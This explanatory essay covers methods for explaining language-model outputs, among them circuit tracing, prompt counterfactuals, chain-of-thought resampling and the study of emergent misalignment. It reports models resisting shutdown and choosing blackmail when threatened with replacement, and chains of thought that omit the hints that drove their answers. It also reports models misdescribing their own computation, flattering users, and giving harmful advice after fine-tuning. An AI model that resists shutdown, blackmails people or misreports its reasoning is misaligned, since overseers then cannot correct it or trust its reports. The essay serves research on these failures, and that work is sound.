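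$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Multiplying a state by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's usual last step gives a ranked list of words. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lists included "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the answer.

If the two-step account is right, "Texas" should rank highly in the middle layers for the Dallas prompt. Because the lens averages over many prompts, a high rank would show that the model's internal state tends to make it say "Texas", but not that "Texas" led to "Austin" on this occasion. To test whether it did, one can measure how strongly the internal state points towards "Texas" and towards "California", swap the two amounts, and let the model continue. If the answer changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento", that would support the Texas step without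 relying on any transcoder.

When the researchers suppressed everything the lens can pick out, the model still wrote fluently and made many simple inferences, but it struggled with harder reasoning. Intermediate steps that could be put into words seem to matter much more for some outputs than for others. In its basic form, the lens covers only concepts that match a single token, and its lists are mostly unreadable in the first third of the network. *J-Space*, by an outside author, reproduces a small example on an open model, which is a start on independent checking.

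### From one prompt to many

One can claim that a model tends to look up the state before the capital only after finding the same steps on other prompts. The Dallas case has held up fairly well. According to *ADAG* (2026), other researchers found very similar steps in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model from a different company. *ADAG* automatically labels and groups features, so one can trace a whole set of questions about capitals without interpreting each graph by hand.

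Addition is an even better case because researchers can check every problem of a given size. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku estimates the rough size of the sum along one path and works out its last digit, 5, along another. When asked, it describes a different method. Ameisen and colleagues found the same kinds of features, connected in the same ways, across all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. But this account doesn't predict the effect of every change to the features. Suppressing the features for "ends in 6" gave 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9 as the last digits. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given a number ending in 2, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91.

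Most features are less general than this. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. A researcher who found a feature for saying "during" on one prompt would often be wrong to expect it on the next. The features found can also depend on the random seed used in the search. Barez and colleagues list this instability among the failings of sparse autoencoders, a related tool for extracting features.

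Li and Subramani measured recurrence more systematically, in five models and six tasks that included addition, logic and school science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they took the top 10 per cent of parts as that prompt's circuit. The parts that appeared in at least half of these circuits formed the task circuit. They then calculated how much of a typical prompt's circuit was also in the task circuit.

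When circuits were made of attention heads and MLP blocks, the median recurrence was 88.6 per cent. This doesn't establish a general mechanism for a task, because removing the task's own circuit lowered accuracy on it by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing a different task's circuit. The parts recurred because the model uses them for nearly everything. When circuits were made of single neurons, removing a task's own circuit did far more damage than removing another's, but the median recurrence was 3.9 per cent. Li and Subramani report preliminary evidence that circuits of features aren't both recurrent and task-specific either.

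The circuits also depended on the method used to find them. Two ways of scoring the same heads and blocks gave circuits for the same task with an overlap of 0.23, which is the number of shared parts divided by the number that appear in at least one circuit. One method's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. If every circuit had 100 parts, the two methods' circuits for the same task would share about 37 parts, while one method's circuits for the two different tasks would share about 72. A circuit diagram from a single method is therefore weak evidence about which parts a task depends on.

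Much of the apparent disagreement between prompts may come from treating different things as one task. A common test sentence mentions two people, as in "Mary and John went to the shop and John gave a drink to", which the model has to complete with "Mary". *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) varied such tasks, for instance by adding a third person or changing the grammar. Circuits found on one variant often failed on another. For some pairs of variants, neither circuit accounted for the model's behaviour on the other variant's prompts.

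*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) therefore starts with a circuit for each prompt and groups similar circuits. The prompts grouped by sentence template, and then by language within each template. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) found more in common between prompts at a coarser level. Some attention heads served the same function whether a prompt gave examples of a task, such as naming capitals, or instructions for it. So an explanation such as "the model looks up the state first" might be true of many phrasings even if the exact features differ.

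Recurrence also changes during training. Li and Subramani found that in OLMo-2-1B, a model with public checkpoints, it peaked within the first 32 billion tokens and then declined. The next checkpoint may therefore not use a mechanism found in the current one. The same caution applies to runs with different random seeds, as the 100 copies of BERT showed.

### When an algorithm describes a network

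"First find the state, then find its capital" is a short algorithm, and the network is an enormous calculation that never mentions states. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, propose a criterion for when such an algorithm truly describes the network. Let $L$ be the network and $H$ the algorithm. A map $\tau$ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and a map $\omega$ translates changes to the network into changes to the algorithm. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if

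$$\tau(\text{Run}(L_i)) = \text{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

for every change $i$ in some agreed set. In words, we get the same result whether we change the network, run it and translate the outcome, or translate the change first and run the algorithm.

In the Dallas example, $\tau$ translates active Texas features into "state = Texas". If we change the state to California, the algorithm returns Sacramento. When Lindsey and colleagues made the matching change to the network, it also answered "Sacramento". The criterion requires this agreement for every state and every city in the set. Activation patching supplies suitable changes because it sets part of the network to the value it has on another prompt.

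Geiger and colleagues describe a small network that matches an algorithm exactly. It receives four numbers, checks whether the first two are equal and whether the last two are equal, and outputs yes if both answers are the same. With inputs 1, 0, 1, 0, both answers are no, so the output is yes. Replacing the hidden units for the first pair with those from a run where that pair was 1, 1 changes the first answer to yes and leaves the second as no. The output should therefore change to no, and it does. One row of hidden units corresponds to nothing in the algorithm, which is acceptable because an abstraction may leave out detail.

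If the translation can be chosen too freely, almost any algorithm fits. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a system that computes the answer for the first pair and computes the final output directly from all four numbers, without separately checking the second pair. The answer for the second pair can always be worked out from the first answer and the output, so if the translation is allowed to combine those two, this system also counts as running the original algorithm.

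In the same way, suppose a model had memorised that Dallas goes with Austin and Oakland with Sacramento. Someone could define its "state" as whichever state has the model's answer as its capital. Changing this "state" to California would by definition mean changing the answer to "Sacramento", so the two-step algorithm would fit perfectly. A network's internal explanation therefore seems to be unique only once we have decided which translations to allow, which is a difficulty for Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who argue that it is unique.

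One reasonable restriction is to match each variable in the algorithm to its own separate group of parts in the network. That rules out the translation that combines the first answer with the output, and it also rules out reading the state off the answer if the answer already has its own variable. Geiger and colleagues think such questions are best explored through generalisation and prediction. For the Dallas prompt, that suggests using features from one question to predict the answer to another. If the California features also changed "Houston" to "Los Angeles" when the prompt asked for the largest city in the state containing Dallas, it would be hard to argue that they only represented the answer "Sacramento".

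### Why the model has this mechanism

Even a complete and faithful trace of how the model produced "Austin" would start from the finished weights. It would show that Texas features promoted the answer, but not why training produced those features, or why the model has a shortcut from Dallas to "Austin" when the two-step route would be enough. The model may have learned the shortcut first, from text that mentions both cities, and kept it as a leftover after learning about states. Or training may have kept strengthening it because the shortcut made the right answer more certain. The finished model's graph could be the same in either case.

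If another model answered "Houston" to the same prompt, comparing traces might show that its features for "capital" were too weak. Finding out why would require examining how that model was trained. In principle, one could apply influence functions to the input of the Texas features instead of to the answer. The training examples that produced the Texas step might be maps, football reports and weather forecasts that never mention Austin.

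## Testing explanations by changing the prompt and asking the model

Tracing an output through a model's internal computation requires the model's weights, which most developers of commercial models don't release. But anyone who can send a prompt can change part of it and see whether the answer changes. People also ask the model why it answered as it did, and then have to work out whether its account is true.

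### Changing one thing and comparing rates

A poet tells an assistant "I wrote this poem" and gets a flattering reply about a bad poem. Perhaps the assistant praises poems more readily when the user wrote them. One could test this explanation as follows:

1. Write a second prompt that differs only in the suspected cause, such as "A stranger wrote this poem".
2. Decide what will count as praise before reading any replies.
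3. Send each prompt many times, with the same settings and in a new conversation each time.
4. Compare how often each prompt gets praise.

Suppose the assistant praises the poem in 132 of 200 replies to the first prompt (66 per cent) and 96 of 200 replies to the second (48 per cent). The difference is 18 percentage points, and its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.66 \times 0.34}{200} + \frac{0.48 \times 0.52}{200}} = 0.049$$

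Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a 95 per cent range of about 8 to 28 points. With only 20 replies to each prompt, the same two rates would give a range of −12 to 48 points, which includes zero, so the wording might have had no effect.

These rates describe a tendency, but they also limit what we can claim about the poet's own reply. At least 18 of every 66 flattering replies, or 27 per cent, depended on the words "I wrote". The share is exactly 27 per cent if those words never turn praise into criticism. It could be as high as 79 per cent (52 out of 66), because 52 per cent of replies about the stranger's poem contained no praise. To say more about one reply, we would have to hold the sampling noise fixed.

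Even a precisely measured difference between the responses to two prompts proves little about its cause. "A stranger wrote this poem" changes the author, but it may also suggest that the user wants a frank opinion. If "My brother wrote this poem" gets as much praise as "I wrote this poem", authorship is probably not what matters. Trying a change that should make no difference, such as "This is a poem I wrote", helps show how much the rate moves when only the phrasing changes.

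The result may also hold for only one poem. Suppose the 200 replies to each prompt cover ten poems, with 20 replies for each, and the difference still averages 18 points but has a standard deviation of 25 points across poems. The 95 per cent range for poems in general is then about 0 to 36 points. Someone who tries twenty irrelevant changes should also expect about one of them to produce a range that excludes zero by chance.

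### Five explanations of one failure

Changing the prompt is most useful when rival explanations predict different results. *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (Garnelo and Czarnecki, 2026) investigates why Claude Opus 4.6 does badly at a routine statistical task. The prompt contains a table of numbers, such as medical measurements, with a label for each row, and the model has to label some new rows. The researchers tested five explanations, changing the input in a different way for each.

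| Explanation | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The groups overlap too much | Move one group away from the other | Accuracy rose a little but stayed far below that of simple statistical methods |
| Plain text hides the columns | Include the right answers as a column | The model copied them almost perfectly at most table sizes |
| Long decimals confuse the model | Round the numbers | No effect |
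| There are too many rows to label at once | Ask for half or a quarter as many | No improvement |
| There are too many columns | Mix the data into more columns | Accuracy fell |

Eight ordinary statistical methods performed as well or better as the number of columns grew. In one version, the extra columns were only mixtures of two original ones, so the task needed no more information than before. Claude's accuracy still fell. The number of columns therefore explains much of Claude's tendency to fail, but not why it mislabeled a particular row. Garnelo and Czarnecki don't claim to know what happens inside the model.

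### Did the models resist shutdown in order to survive?

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI agents, tested whether reasoning models would resist shutdown. Its fundraising appeal, *Help keep AI under human control*, reports that some models interfered with the shutdown mechanism even when explicitly told not to. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, which Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda published in July 2025, tests two explanations of this behaviour.

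In their version of the test, Gemini 2.5 Pro requests maths problems one at a time and has to submit all its answers at the end. The third problem comes with a notice that the next request will shut the machine down, which would prevent Gemini from finishing the task.

One explanation is that the model values its own survival. If so, it should resist even when the instructions are clear, resist more when the threat is greater, and perhaps resist after finishing its work. The other explanation is that the user gave two conflicting instructions without ranking them. In that case, the resistance should disappear once the user ranks the instructions or removes the conflict. The researchers ran 1,000 episodes of each version below.

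| Version | Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| The user says in advance to allow shutdown | 84% |
| The user adds that allowing shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| As above, but the model will also be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, with shutdown only after Gemini submits its answers | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, with 500 samples each. Perfect records don't rule out rare resistance. If Gemini resisted in 0.3 per cent of episodes, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing 1,000 episodes without resistance.

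The 7 per cent figure covers only episodes in which Gemini immediately requested the next problem. The researchers counted everything else as non-compliance, including attempts to submit answers early or save them, so Gemini did not necessarily sabotage the shutdown in the other 93 per cent. Palisade had counted only successful sabotage.

These results count heavily against a strong survival drive in this setting, but they are weaker evidence that ambiguity was the cause. The wording that raised compliance from 84 to 100 per cent also told Gemini to keep requesting problems. The researchers had noticed that Gemini sometimes stopped without making a request, treating this as the way to accept shutdown. Some of the improvement may have come from correcting that mistake.

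An instruction can also suppress a behaviour without showing what caused it, just as aspirin can relieve a headache that wasn't caused by a lack of aspirin. The test in the last row of the table avoids this problem because the researchers removed the conflict without adding an overriding instruction.

Gemini may also have treated the shutdown notice as part of the real challenge. Its written reasoning raised this possibility in 89 per cent of the non-compliant episodes with the advance instruction and 33 per cent of those without it. If Gemini did treat the notice as a puzzle, its behaviour is poor evidence of how it would respond to a shutdown it took to be genuine.

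Palisade had meanwhile tried its own clearer instructions, which did not eliminate the resistance. Google DeepMind's researchers ran Palisade's wording in their test and confirmed that it worked less well than theirs. They concluded that the models were very sensitive to wording and that the test was too noisy to measure a mild preference for survival.

The two groups disagree less than this suggests. Palisade Research set out to test whether models would resist shutdown to keep pursuing their goals, which is different from valuing survival for its own sake. A model that resists to finish its maths problems should comply once it has finished them, as Gemini did.

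A commenter on the DeepMind post made the related objection that almost any goal is easier to achieve if the system keeps running, so a model may resist shutdown for that reason until an explicit instruction outweighs it. One of the researchers replied that goals a model takes from its prompt, which the prompt can also limit, differ from goals it carries between contexts. Ambiguity and the pursuit of the task both fit every row of the table, so the table can't show which is the better description. Another commenter suggested giving a model its goal through fine-tuning instead of the prompt, then testing whether it resists.

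Changing the prompt explained why Gemini resisted under one set of instructions rather than another, but not why training had produced a model that would put a maths task ahead of a shutdown notice. Palisade suspects that current training methods make models pursue tasks too aggressively, but testing that would require models trained differently. Palisade also acknowledges that most behavioural research shows only that a model can do something under certain conditions, which reveals less than one would like about when and why it does so.

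### Resampling a step of the reasoning

Many current models write a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning, before they answer. The text of this reasoning becomes part of the input for everything that follows, so researchers can change one step of it in much the same way as they change a prompt. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, go through a chain of thought sentence by sentence. At each sentence they do the following:

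1. Keep everything before the sentence and delete the rest.
2. Let the model write a new continuation, and repeat this 100 times.
3. Keep the continuations whose first sentence differs in meaning from the deleted one.
4. Compare their final answers with those from 100 continuations that include the original sentence.

They measure the difference between the two sets of answers with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If $p_a$ is the share of answer $a$ without the original sentence and $q_a$ is its share with the sentence, the divergence is

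$$D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_a p_a \log \frac{p_a}{q_a}$$

The divergence is zero if the sentence makes no difference. If the model gives the right answer 30 per cent of the time without the sentence and 80 per cent with it, and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, the divergence is $0.3 \log(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 \log(0.7/0.2)$, or 0.58.

In one example, the model was asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The answer is 19. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, which would give 20, but the first 6 is 0110 in binary and its leading zero doesn't count. At first the model's reasoning led toward 20, and its chance of ending with the right answer fell from the sixth sentence to the twelfth. The chance rose sharply at the thirteenth sentence, where the model switched to a plan to convert the number to decimal first.

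An older technique, which interrupts the model after each sentence and forces an immediate answer, would have missed this. After the thirteenth sentence, the model's reasoning had settled on a better method but did not yet include the arithmetic, so a forced answer was still wrong. Resampling lets the model work through the arithmetic before it answers.

Bogdan and colleagues analysed 20 chains of thought from a model with 14 billion weights, on ten maths problems that it solved between 25 and 75 per cent of the time. Sentences in which the model made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step affected the answer more than sentences in which it did calculations. This makes sense if the plan largely determines which calculations follow. The answer still depends on the calculation, but the model would have done it in most continuations anyway.

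Resampling can underestimate a sentence's effect if the model makes the same point again later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore resampled until the idea no longer appeared anywhere in the reasoning. They applied this to a test scenario in which a model that faces replacement can blackmail an employee. For each of four reasoning models, they took 20 chains of thought that led to blackmail.

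Some of these contained sentences about the importance of the model's own survival. These were the easiest to get rid of, and removing them hardly changed how often the model chose blackmail (a divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003). With only two possible outcomes, a change from 50 to 53 per cent would give a divergence of about 0.002. Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail had a larger effect.

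Macar and colleagues suggest that the statements about survival were rationalisations rather than causes, which seems right for the sentences themselves. But the news of the replacement was still in the prompt, and it could have influenced the plan even if the model never wrote about survival. Testing for that influence would require changing the prompt as well.

The same study shows that the choice of replacement text affects the result. Earlier studies often inserted sentences that people had written. In the blackmail scenario and a similar one about whistleblowing, handwritten sentences meant to discourage the behaviour had little effect on how often it happened. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model itself produced at the same point had much larger effects, and some eliminated the behaviour. The model's later text depends only on the words before it, whoever wrote them, so the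 difference must come from the wording and how well it fits the context. Macar and colleagues found that models often ignored or quickly overrode sentences that fitted badly. So if a handwritten edit to a step has little effect, that is weak evidence that the step doesn't matter.

### Asking the model

A chain of thought comes before the answer and can affect it, but an explanation the user asks for afterwards comes too late to have caused the answer.

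The best-known example of a false explanation is Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it added 36 and 59. Claude computed the sum along two separate paths, but when Lindsey and colleagues asked how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, writing the 5, carrying the 1 and adding up the tens. Claude had presumably learned that explanation from people's descriptions of arithmetic, but learned to add from the many sums in its training text.

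Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that this problem is general. A model produces an explanation by predicting tokens, just as it produced the answer. If it has no access to a record of the earlier computation, the explanation can't be based on what happened. Sarkar calls such statements "exoplanations", because they come from outside the process they are supposed to describe. He thinks they can still help users evaluate an answer, as long as users don't mistake them for reports of how the model produced it.

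The argument depends on whether the model has access to its earlier computation. A transformer has some access, because attention can draw on internal results from earlier positions in the conversation, including those where the model produced its answer. Whether the model uses this information when it explains itself is an empirical question, and in the case of 36 + 59 it evidently didn't.

### Hints that the reasoning doesn't mention

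Researchers can measure how often a chain of thought leaves out something that affected the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions. When the models switched to the answer in the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 about 39 per cent. The models had answered differently without the hint, so the hint mattered, and a chain of thought that omits it is at best incomplete.

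Macar and colleagues studied how a hint can influence a model's answer without appearing in its reasoning. They used questions with hints such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", and ran a model with 14 billion weights on each question 100 times with the hint and 100 times without it. On 40 questions, the hint made the suggested wrong answer at least 10 percentage points more likely. For each of these questions, they chose one chain of thought that reached the suggested answer without mentioning the hint. They then pasted its opening sentences after the same question without the hint, let the model continue, and repeated this with longer and longer openings.

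The more of the reasoning Macar and colleagues pasted in, the more often the model gave the suggested answer. The rate usually rose gradually, with no single sentence causing most of the increase. They call this "nudged reasoning" and argue that the hint slightly affects many choices along the way, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider. The word "Wait", which often introduces a second thought, appeared 30 per cent less often when there was a hint.

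Any chain of thought that ends in B would probably push the model towards B, even if no hint had influenced it. The gradual rise therefore shows that the text pushes the model towards the answer, but not how much of the text is due to the hint. The drop in "Wait" is better evidence of the hint's effect, because it comes from comparing reasoning with and without a hint.

If this account is right, a chain of thought can help cause an answer and still omit another cause. The poet's assistant might give several reasons for liking the poem, and changing those reasons might change its verdict. But the words "I wrote" could have influenced which reasons it gave.

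### Training a model to describe its own computation

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (first released in November 2025, revised in February 2026), Li, Guo and colleagues tried to make self-explanations more accurate by training models on the results of experiments.

In one experiment, researchers gave Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, multiple-choice questions with and without a hint such as "Hint: A" at the end, and recorded whether its most likely answer changed. They chose the questions so that the hint changed the answer in about half of them. They then trained a copy of the model to predict, without running the comparison, whether removing the hint would change the answer and what the new answer would be.

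In a second experiment, the trained copy had to predict what Qwen would output after activation patching. For comparison, the team trained a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, to make the same predictions about Qwen. The table shows how often each model got the whole prediction right.

| Model making the predictions about Qwen3-8B | Removing a hint | Patching an internal state |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, after training | 83.4% | 64.0% |
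| Llama-3.1-8B, after training | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, without this training | 8.9% | 5.0% |

Without the training, Qwen predicted that its answer would change for only 8.6 per cent of the hint questions. This supports Sarkar's warning about the explanations that ordinary models give. But the trained copy's results are hard to reconcile with the claim that language models can't explain themselves at all. Its predictions are also useful explanations by Woodward's standard, because they describe how a particular change would have altered the answer.

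Li and colleagues think the trained copy did better than Llama because it had privileged access to Qwen's internal workings. Another of their experiments suggests that similarity to the model being described may be enough. They trained several models to describe what particular internal features of Llama-3.1-8B respond to, and a judge model scored the descriptions out of 100. Llama-3.1-8B got 76.2 for describing its own features. An earlier version, Llama-3-8B, did about as well, with 77.0, while Qwen3-8B got 70.3. They also found that a model described another's features better when their internal activity was more similar.

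Another limit is that training changes the copy's weights, so the copy learns to describe the original model rather than the computation it is now performing. In the hint experiment, the copy only had to predict how one kind of change would affect the most likely next token, which is much easier than describing a long chain of thought, and about one in six of its predictions was still wrong. Li and colleagues recommend checking such explanations against experiments whenever the stakes are high.

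### Written reasoning in late 2026

The evidence available in late 2026 still doesn't justify accepting a model's written reasoning without checking it. Resampling shows that the reasoning often affects the answer, but the tests with hints show that it can omit a cause of that answer. Training models to report such causes has worked only in narrow experiments. In their 2026 survey of interpretability, Barez and colleagues treat models that interpret themselves as a separate research programme and discuss how to validate what the models report.

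*Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) describes a method that doesn't rely on the content of the reasoning. The method trains a small add-on to edit a model's internal state at each token, so that the model behaves as if the prompt had been different. Cancelling one edit at a time and rerunning the later layers helps locate where in the response the change of prompt takes effect. This could reveal where a hint influences a chain of thought that never mentions it, but it requires access to the model's internal state.

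Newer models still sometimes give inaccurate accounts of their own behaviour. In their study of tables, Garnelo and Czarnecki also gave Claude Opus 4.6 twenty simple tasks in which it labelled points on a plane and stated the rule it had used. In six tasks, both the labels and the rule fitted the pattern in the data. In four, the labels mostly fitted but the rule described a different pattern, so Claude can't have been following the rule it stated. In the other ten, neither fitted, but this doesn't by itself show that Claude misreported its rule, because it might have faithfully followed a bad one.

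The researchers also tried to reproduce Claude's labels with simple methods. The best was a Gaussian process, a standard statistical technique that here labelled each point mainly by the examples nearest to it. It agreed with Claude on 91.6 per cent of points across the twenty tasks. In the four tasks where Claude labelled the points well but stated the wrong rule, the Gaussian process would probably have predicted Claude's next label better than the rule Claude stated.

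## Two behaviours traced from training to output

Editing prompts, tracing training examples and changing a model's internal state each test a different part of the path from training to an output. Researchers have followed most of that path for two strange behaviours: a habit of mentioning goblins, and a tendency to give harmful advice after training on insecure computer code. In each case, interventions support some of the steps, while others rest on correlations or on inferences from how training generally works.

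### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models kept mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. The company first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, when staff checked GPT-5.1's replies for verbal tics after users complained that it was overfamiliar. A safety researcher had noticed the word "goblin" a few times and asked them to include it in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch of GPT-5.1, and "gremlin" by 52 per cent.

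Mentions of goblins and gremlins rose further with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation linked them to users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality. This option added a system prompt that told the model to be "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise". Developers had also rewarded this style during reinforcement learning. OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare training answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same task that didn't.

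| Link | Evidence | Rests on |
|---|---|---|
| The Nerdy prompt makes goblins more likely | Nerdy replies were 2.5 per cent of all replies but contained 66.7 per cent of "goblin" mentions | Correlation |
| | Mentions by GPT-5.4 Thinking fell when OpenAI retired the personality in mid-March 2026 | Intervention, with no comparison group |
| The Nerdy reward favoured creature words | In 76.2 per cent of datasets, answers with these words scored higher | Correlation |
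| The reward made the words more common | Mentions under the Nerdy prompt rose during training | Correlation, plus inference from how reinforcement learning works |
| The habit spread to other replies | Mentions without the prompt rose by nearly the same proportion | Correlation |
| Reused outputs strengthened the habit | The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many goblins and gremlins | Inference |

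The shares in the first row imply that an average Nerdy reply contained about 78 times as many goblins as an average reply without the personality:

$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5} \approx 78$$

Some of this difference may arise because people who choose a nerdy assistant ask more often about fantasy games. The drop in March is better evidence that the prompt mattered.

The comparison of rewards used answers to the same problem, so it avoids differences in topic. But the answers that mentioned goblins may have been more playful throughout, and the reward was meant to favour playfulness. Replacing "goblin" with "bug" in the same answer and scoring it again could show whether the word itself earned a higher score. The result would matter less for explaining why the habit grew, because reinforcement learning makes everything in a well-rewarded answer more probable.

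Goblins also became more common in replies without the Nerdy prompt, as we would expect if training on Nerdy answers changed weights that affect other replies too. Suppose the share of replies with a goblin rose from 1 to 4 per cent under the prompt and from 0.02 to 0.08 per cent without it. The log-odds would have risen by almost the same amount, 1.42 with the prompt and 1.39 without it. However, any other change in training that favoured goblins everywhere would have produced the same pattern. A second training run without the Nerdy reward could distinguish the two explanations, but OpenAI doesn't report one.

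The last row of the table covers a feedback loop that the company proposes. The reward makes the tic more common in the model's answers, developers reuse some of those answers as fine-tuning examples, and training on them makes the tic even more common. GPT-5.5 launched without the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did. This fits the loop, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so the Nerdy reward may also have affected it directly.

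OpenAI has since removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data. For GPT-5.5 in Codex, it added an instruction to suppress such words and published a command that removes the instruction, so users can compare the model's replies with and without it. OpenAI's account includes no figures for a model trained after both training changes. Even if such a model stopped mentioning goblins, we wouldn't know whether the reward or the reused data had mattered more.

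### One reply with a goblin in it

Suppose a user who hasn't selected the Nerdy personality asks GPT-5.1 why a program crashes and gets a reply that attributes the crash to "a little goblin" in the code. Before applying OpenAI's explanation, we should check that the reply is an example of the habit. A goblin in a reply about a fantasy game needs no special explanation, and OpenAI found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

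Even among replies about software, some would have mentioned goblins anyway. If use of the word rose by 175 per cent, there were 275 mentions after GPT-5.1 launched for every 100 before. Assuming that people asked the same number and kinds of questions in both periods, at least 175 of those 275 mentions, or 64 per cent, depended on whatever changed with the launch. For "gremlin", the figure is 34 per cent. Nobody can tell from the text of a reply whether it belongs to this share.

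How much the account explains about this reply depends on what the reply is compared with. The account gives a plausible reason why GPT-5.1 was more likely than an earlier model to mention a goblin. If the user had chosen the Nerdy personality, its system prompt would help explain why this reply mentioned a goblin and a reply without that prompt did not. But if the user sends the same question again and gets an answer with no goblin, only random sampling explains the difference.

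The account doesn't explain why the word appeared before anyone rewarded it. Reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the model produces, so the model must already have mentioned goblins occasionally. OpenAI acknowledges that the habit may have started before GPT-5.1 but doesn't trace its origin. The source may be human writing, since people have long blamed gremlins for faults in machines.

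Because of this gap, we don't know why the tic was "goblin" and not, say, "pixie", but it doesn't undermine the explanation of why the word became more common. Nautiyal's experiments, which taught a small model to say "QZXBT", show how one could separate a word's origin from the effect of rewarding it. In one run of the earlier version, the model still produced the word on about 65 per cent of test prompts after retraining without the rewarded answers, because supervised examples had already introduced it. Chance also mattered, since in three runs of the main experiment that differed only in their seeds, the model ended up producing the word on 100, 40 and 70 per cent of test prompts.

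### From insecure code to harmful answers

In February 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported a much more serious side effect of training. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with replies containing security flaws the user hadn't asked for. The model then gave harmful answers to some questions unrelated to programming, and argued for enslaving humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) reports that this did not happen after training on secure code, or on insecure code that the prompt presented as being for harmless educational purposes, so flawed code alone doesn't seem to be enough to cause it.

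Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When a user asked a version of GPT-4o trained on incorrect car advice for ten ways to make money quickly, its list began with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. The original model suggested freelance work. Models trained on correct advice showed no such change.

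The size of the effect varies a lot. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open-weight models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security answers. They asked each model eight open-ended questions 30 times each and had a judge model score the answers. Between 17 and 35 per cent of the answers were harmful but coherent, compared with at most one in 240 after fine-tuning on good answers in the same fields. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), fine-tuning on insecure code had a weaker effect. At one checkpoint, three seeds gave misalignment rates of 4.3, 1.8 and 2.8 per cent, compared with zero before fine-tuning.

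The effect also depends on the starting model. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) notes that in the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, insecure code has this effect only on versions specialised for programming.

### A character inside the model

Wang and colleagues looked for an internal change that could connect bad code with bad advice about money. They used a sparse autoencoder to separate GPT-4o's internal activity into 2.1 million features. They ranked the features by how much more active they became after fine-tuning on bad data, then tested the top 1,000 by steering. This means adding a multiple of a feature's direction $d$ to the model's internal state $h$ at every token:

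$$h' = h + \alpha d$$

A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the feature and a negative one weakens it. The feature with the strongest effect responds most to quotations from morally questionable characters, so the team named it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give harmful answers, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models give fewer. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that weakening the feature almost eliminated harmful answers from the model trained on insecure code, but not from the one trained on bad legal information.

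| Link | Evidence | Rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Bad examples cause harmful answers elsewhere | Models fine-tuned on bad examples compared with models fine-tuned on good ones | Intervention |
| Bad examples make persona features more active | The features measured after each kind of fine-tuning | Intervention |
| Persona features affect harmful answers | Steering in both directions | Intervention |
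| Training strengthens these features because they make the bad examples easier to predict | Proposed by Wang and colleagues | Inference |
| The features come from text about villains | Web pages that activate them strongly | Correlation |

The steering experiments show that the feature can produce harmful answers and that changing it can prevent them, but not that fine-tuning works only through this feature. Steering strongly enough to produce misalignment sometimes made replies incoherent or cut them short, and OpenAI says the method can feel like a "blunt instrument".

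Vetter and colleagues repeated the approach on their four models. Strengthening one feature of Gemma 3 27B produced harmful answers 62 per cent of the time, compared with at most 35 per cent after fine-tuning. Strengthening randomly chosen features almost never had this effect, so disturbing the model doesn't explain it. But in two of the models, weakening the feature that best produced harmful answers didn't reliably prevent them, which suggests that fine-tuning hadn't worked mainly through that feature.

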